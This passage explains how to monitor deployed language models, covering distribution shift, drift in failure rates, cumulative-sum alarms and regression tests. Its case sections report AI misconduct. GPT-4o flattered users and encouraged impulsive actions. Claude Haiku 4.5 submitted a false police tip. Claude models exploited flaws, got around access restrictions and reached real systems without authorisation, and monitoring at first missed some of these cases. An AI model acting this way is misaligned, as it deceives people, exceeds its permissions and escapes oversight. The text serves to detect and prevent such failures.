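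The three rows average 73%, which the paper's abstract calls a "73% average loss". This is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in accuracy. A model could lose that many comparisons even if its answers were only slightly worse and nearly all still acceptable.

The size of the shift doesn't explain the size of the losses either. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, but the models lost about twice as often across user groups. This is probably partly because in the time settings both models learned from earlier prompts and the rival had also seen some later ones, while in the other settings the two models learned from entirely different groups.

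Repeated prompts may also have helped the rivals. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of the prompts and noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. They kept the test prompts out of the rival's training data, but near copies could have remained there. A few heavy users could also supply much of the data for one city, in which case the result for places would partly reflect familiarity with those users' habits.

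The three base models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters and learned to follow instructions from WildChat alone. Developers of frontier models train on far more varied data and update it regularly, so a change of city would probably reduce their models' performance much less. LENS is therefore better evidence that prompts change than of how much those changes hurt a current frontier model. In the sample LENS examined, for example, later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, while earlier ones were more casual.

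### Variation within one release

The failure rates of frontier models drift over time. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 series. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. But in the categories that varied most, the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

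Some of the variation within a release may come from OpenAI's edits to system prompts and other adjustments, and some may be chance. The study sampled an average of about 40,000 conversations a week. In a sample of that size, a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would appear about four times a week, so two cases one week and six the next would be unremarkable. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in the week after release may be a poor guide to the rate two months later.

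### Raising an alarm

A service that grades a sample of conversations every day needs a rule for deciding when a rise in failures is real. Reacting to every bad day will waste time on noise, but waiting for one terrible day may miss a moderate rise that lasts for months.

A cumulative sum adds up small excesses instead. The service chooses an allowance $k$, a little above the normal failure rate, and a threshold $h$. If $x_t$ is the failure rate on day $t$, the running total is

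$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and the alarm goes off when $C_t$ passes $h$. The total never drops below zero, so a long run of good days can't hide a later rise. With an allowance of 3 and a threshold of 6, a week might begin like this:

| Day | Failure rate | Rate minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
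| 5 | 6% | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 5% | 2 | 7 |

The alarm goes off on day six. A rule that checked each day separately against a 6% limit would not have triggered an alarm, because no single day's failure rate exceeded 6%.

A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. With a threshold of 3, the alarm would have gone off on day five. Suppose the service grades 100 conversations a day and the true failure rate stays at 2%. Chance alone then sets off the alarm about once in 1,000 days with a threshold of 6, and about once in 90 days with a threshold of 3. If the service monitors 20 separate kinds of question this way, even a threshold of 6 gives a false alarm about every 50 days.

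Smaller rises take longer to detect. If the true rate jumps from 2% to 5%, the alarm goes off after about four days on average. If it rises only to 3.5%, the alarm takes about ten days, because the total grows by only half a point a day.

These figures assume that conversations are independent. Xie stresses that they often aren't, because a user's next prompt depends on the last reply. One frustrated tenant who asks the same question ten times could add ten failures to one day's count. Sampling at most one conversation per tenant would reduce this problem.

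An alarm also responds only to changes in the failure rate. If the model has given wrong deadlines at the same rate since release, those failures never set it off. A rise in failures on a small group of questions also barely changes the overall rate. If questions about deadlines make up 5% of the total and their failure rate doubles from 30% to 60%, the overall rate goes up by only 1.5 points.

After an alarm, the service can have people review the conversations, switch to an older model or turn off the affected feature while it looks for the cause. Xie adds that earlier reliability estimates may no longer hold after such a change, so the service would need to measure reliability again.

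#### Missing labels and private conversations

The cumulative sum requires a grade for every sampled conversation, but the correct grade may not be known until later. A tenant might learn that a date was wrong only when a court rejects the claim. A grader model can grade the conversation the same day, but a change to the grader can look like a change in the model. If the provider updates the grader and it becomes stricter about Spanish answers, the measured failure rate will rise even though the answers are the same. The service can check for this by having the grader mark the same set of human-graded answers every week.

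Privacy limits what a developer can see. The ChatGPT figures, for example, leave out temporary chats and business accounts. If companies use a model differently from the general public, a failure common at work could go unnoticed.

Deleting data also makes past failures harder to investigate. Tenants tell the service about debts and illnesses, so it has good reason to delete their conversations after a month. But if it discovers a new kind of failure in June, it can't check whether the same thing happened in March. It could keep grades and broad topic labels for longer, though these would only cover failures that somebody already knew to look for.

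### Why did the inputs change?

Since it often takes time to learn whether a model's predictions were right, many companies watch its inputs instead and treat a large shift as a warning. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, explain why this isn't enough. Their example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. One week, the recorded listening time drops. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the data pipeline may have failed to match some customers with their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case those customers are no more likely to cancel than before. The model receives similar inputs in both cases.

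How to estimate the drop in accuracy depends on its cause. If the customers have changed, the company can use importance weighting, which gives each old, labelled example a weight equal to its group's new share divided by the group's old share. This is the calculation at the start of the section in another form. When the weak group grows from 5% to 30%, its questions get a weight of 6 and the others a weight of about 0.74, and the weighted accuracy on the old test is 76.4%. The company doesn't need any new labels, but it has to assume that the model is as accurate within each group as it was before.

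If the recording has changed, that assumption fails, because the people with zero listening time are no longer the same kind of people. Another method, optimal transport, suits this case better. It matches each new record with an old one and assumes that the true outcome stayed the same. Leest and colleagues tried both methods on simulated changes to the streaming data. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

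| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, the company would have done better to assume that nothing had happened.

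One solution is to find what went wrong in the data pipeline and reproduce it. Data systems often log whether two tables joined correctly and how old the data is. If ages are now missing for 60% of customers, the company can delete the same share from its old data, adjust the mix of customers, and run the model on the result. The old data has labels, so the company can measure how much worse the model does. In tests on streaming data with missing values, estimates of the model's F1 score made this way were off by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting alone and 11.2 for assuming no change.

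A large shift in the data does not always do much harm. In one simulated week, a substantial share of customer profiles failed to load, but fixing this would hardly have improved the predictions. Reversing a change in how the system recorded payment types would have helped most. In another week, correcting an out-of-date listening record would have slightly lowered the model's F1 score.

The method also missed a sharp deterioration in the eighth week of a twelve-week example, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but it was unrelated to the faults they had introduced. The method therefore had no fault to reproduce, and the true outcomes arrived only after 37 days. In the main tests, they optimistically assumed that the company had correctly identified every fault.

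These experiments all used models that make predictions from tables of data, so the error figures don't carry over to language models, but the ambiguity does. If the tenants' service suddenly sees many more questions with no lease attached, tenants may have stopped uploading their leases, or the upload tool may have broken. Better answers to questions without a lease would help in the first case, but in the second, someone needs to fix the tool.

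### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small share of users try a new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers who tried it by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease.

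OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't measure sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. The A/B test couldn't make up for this, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often enjoy being agreed with. The update also added these ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A test is unlikely to reveal that training has overemphasized something if the test rewards it too.

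Over the weekend, OpenAI watched how people used the model and read their feedback, which made it clear by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The large number of users probably helped OpenAI respond quickly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, reported 500 million users a week. A problem that affects one person in 10,000 would reach 50,000 of them, and some would complain in public. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include only about ten affected people. A small tenants' advice service has far fewer users, so it can't count on complaints to reveal a fault within a weekend.

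### The false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. This was false, and the page didn't contain a description.

In an automated exercise at Anthropic, the model had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the instructions told it never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions presumably hadn't considered that submitting an ordinary form could mislead a murder investigation.

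The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Most of the cases show what Anthropic calls persistence, in which the model gets around an obstacle instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

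Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. No investigator had received it, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models.

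A cumulative sum would have missed this form, because one form among a huge number of logged actions doesn't noticeably change any failure rate. Rare and serious actions need a rule that responds to a single event, such as holding every form addressed to an outside website until a person or another program approves it. This rule would also have worked despite the gap in the instructions, because nobody has to predict which forms could do harm.

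Searching old logs is a weaker safeguard, partly because the search can miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for the evaluation group METR.

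Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, less than three weeks before it found the police tip. Anthropic regards the tip as much less severe than the four cases, so it doesn't contradict the September result, but it does show that the logs still held surprises after the search.

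### Turning failures into regression tests

A developer can keep the input that triggered a confirmed failure as a regression test and rerun it on every new version to check that the failure hasn't come back. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks.

Suppose the tenants' service finds that its model gives the wrong deadline for a notice served on 31 December. It could build a regression test as follows:

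1. Save everything the model received, including the system prompt, the earlier messages and any documents it retrieved. The same question might not cause the failure without them.
2. Record the correct answer and how to grade it. Here, a program can compare the model's date with the right one.
3. Add variants, such as notices served on other dates or described in other words. Otherwise a developer could fix the one question without fixing the problem.
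4. Add similar questions that the model already answers correctly, to catch a repair that goes too far. A model trained to be less sycophantic might start to disagree with people who are right.
5. Run each question several times. A model that still fails 30% of the time has a 17% chance of passing five runs in a row, but less than a 0.1% chance of passing 20.

Testing for the police tip would need a different set-up. The developer could copy the website into a sandbox and record whether the model sends the form. A program can check this without judging the model's intentions, and no real police department is involved.

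The service should run these tests after every change, including an edit to the system prompt or an update to its legal database. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so didn't announce it in advance.

A regression test can only cover failures that someone has already found. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was little better than chance at predicting the direction of large changes.

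Choosing prompts this way also makes new models look better than they are. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 500 of 10,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the regression tests are the 500 prompts the old model failed, the new model will fail only about 25 of them. The failure rate on the tests drops from 100% to 5%, although the new model is no better overall. Its other 475 or so failures are on prompts that the tests leave out.

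The tests also go out of date. If a new statute changes the notice period, the stored answer becomes wrong, and a model that gives the correct period will fail the test. If tenants start pasting in whole leases instead of asking short questions, a set of short questions becomes less representative of how they use the service. The service therefore needs to keep grading fresh random samples of conversations alongside its regression tests. When a sample reveals a new kind of failure, the service can check for it with new questions, as it did with deadlines, and add those questions to the regression tests if they confirm the failure.
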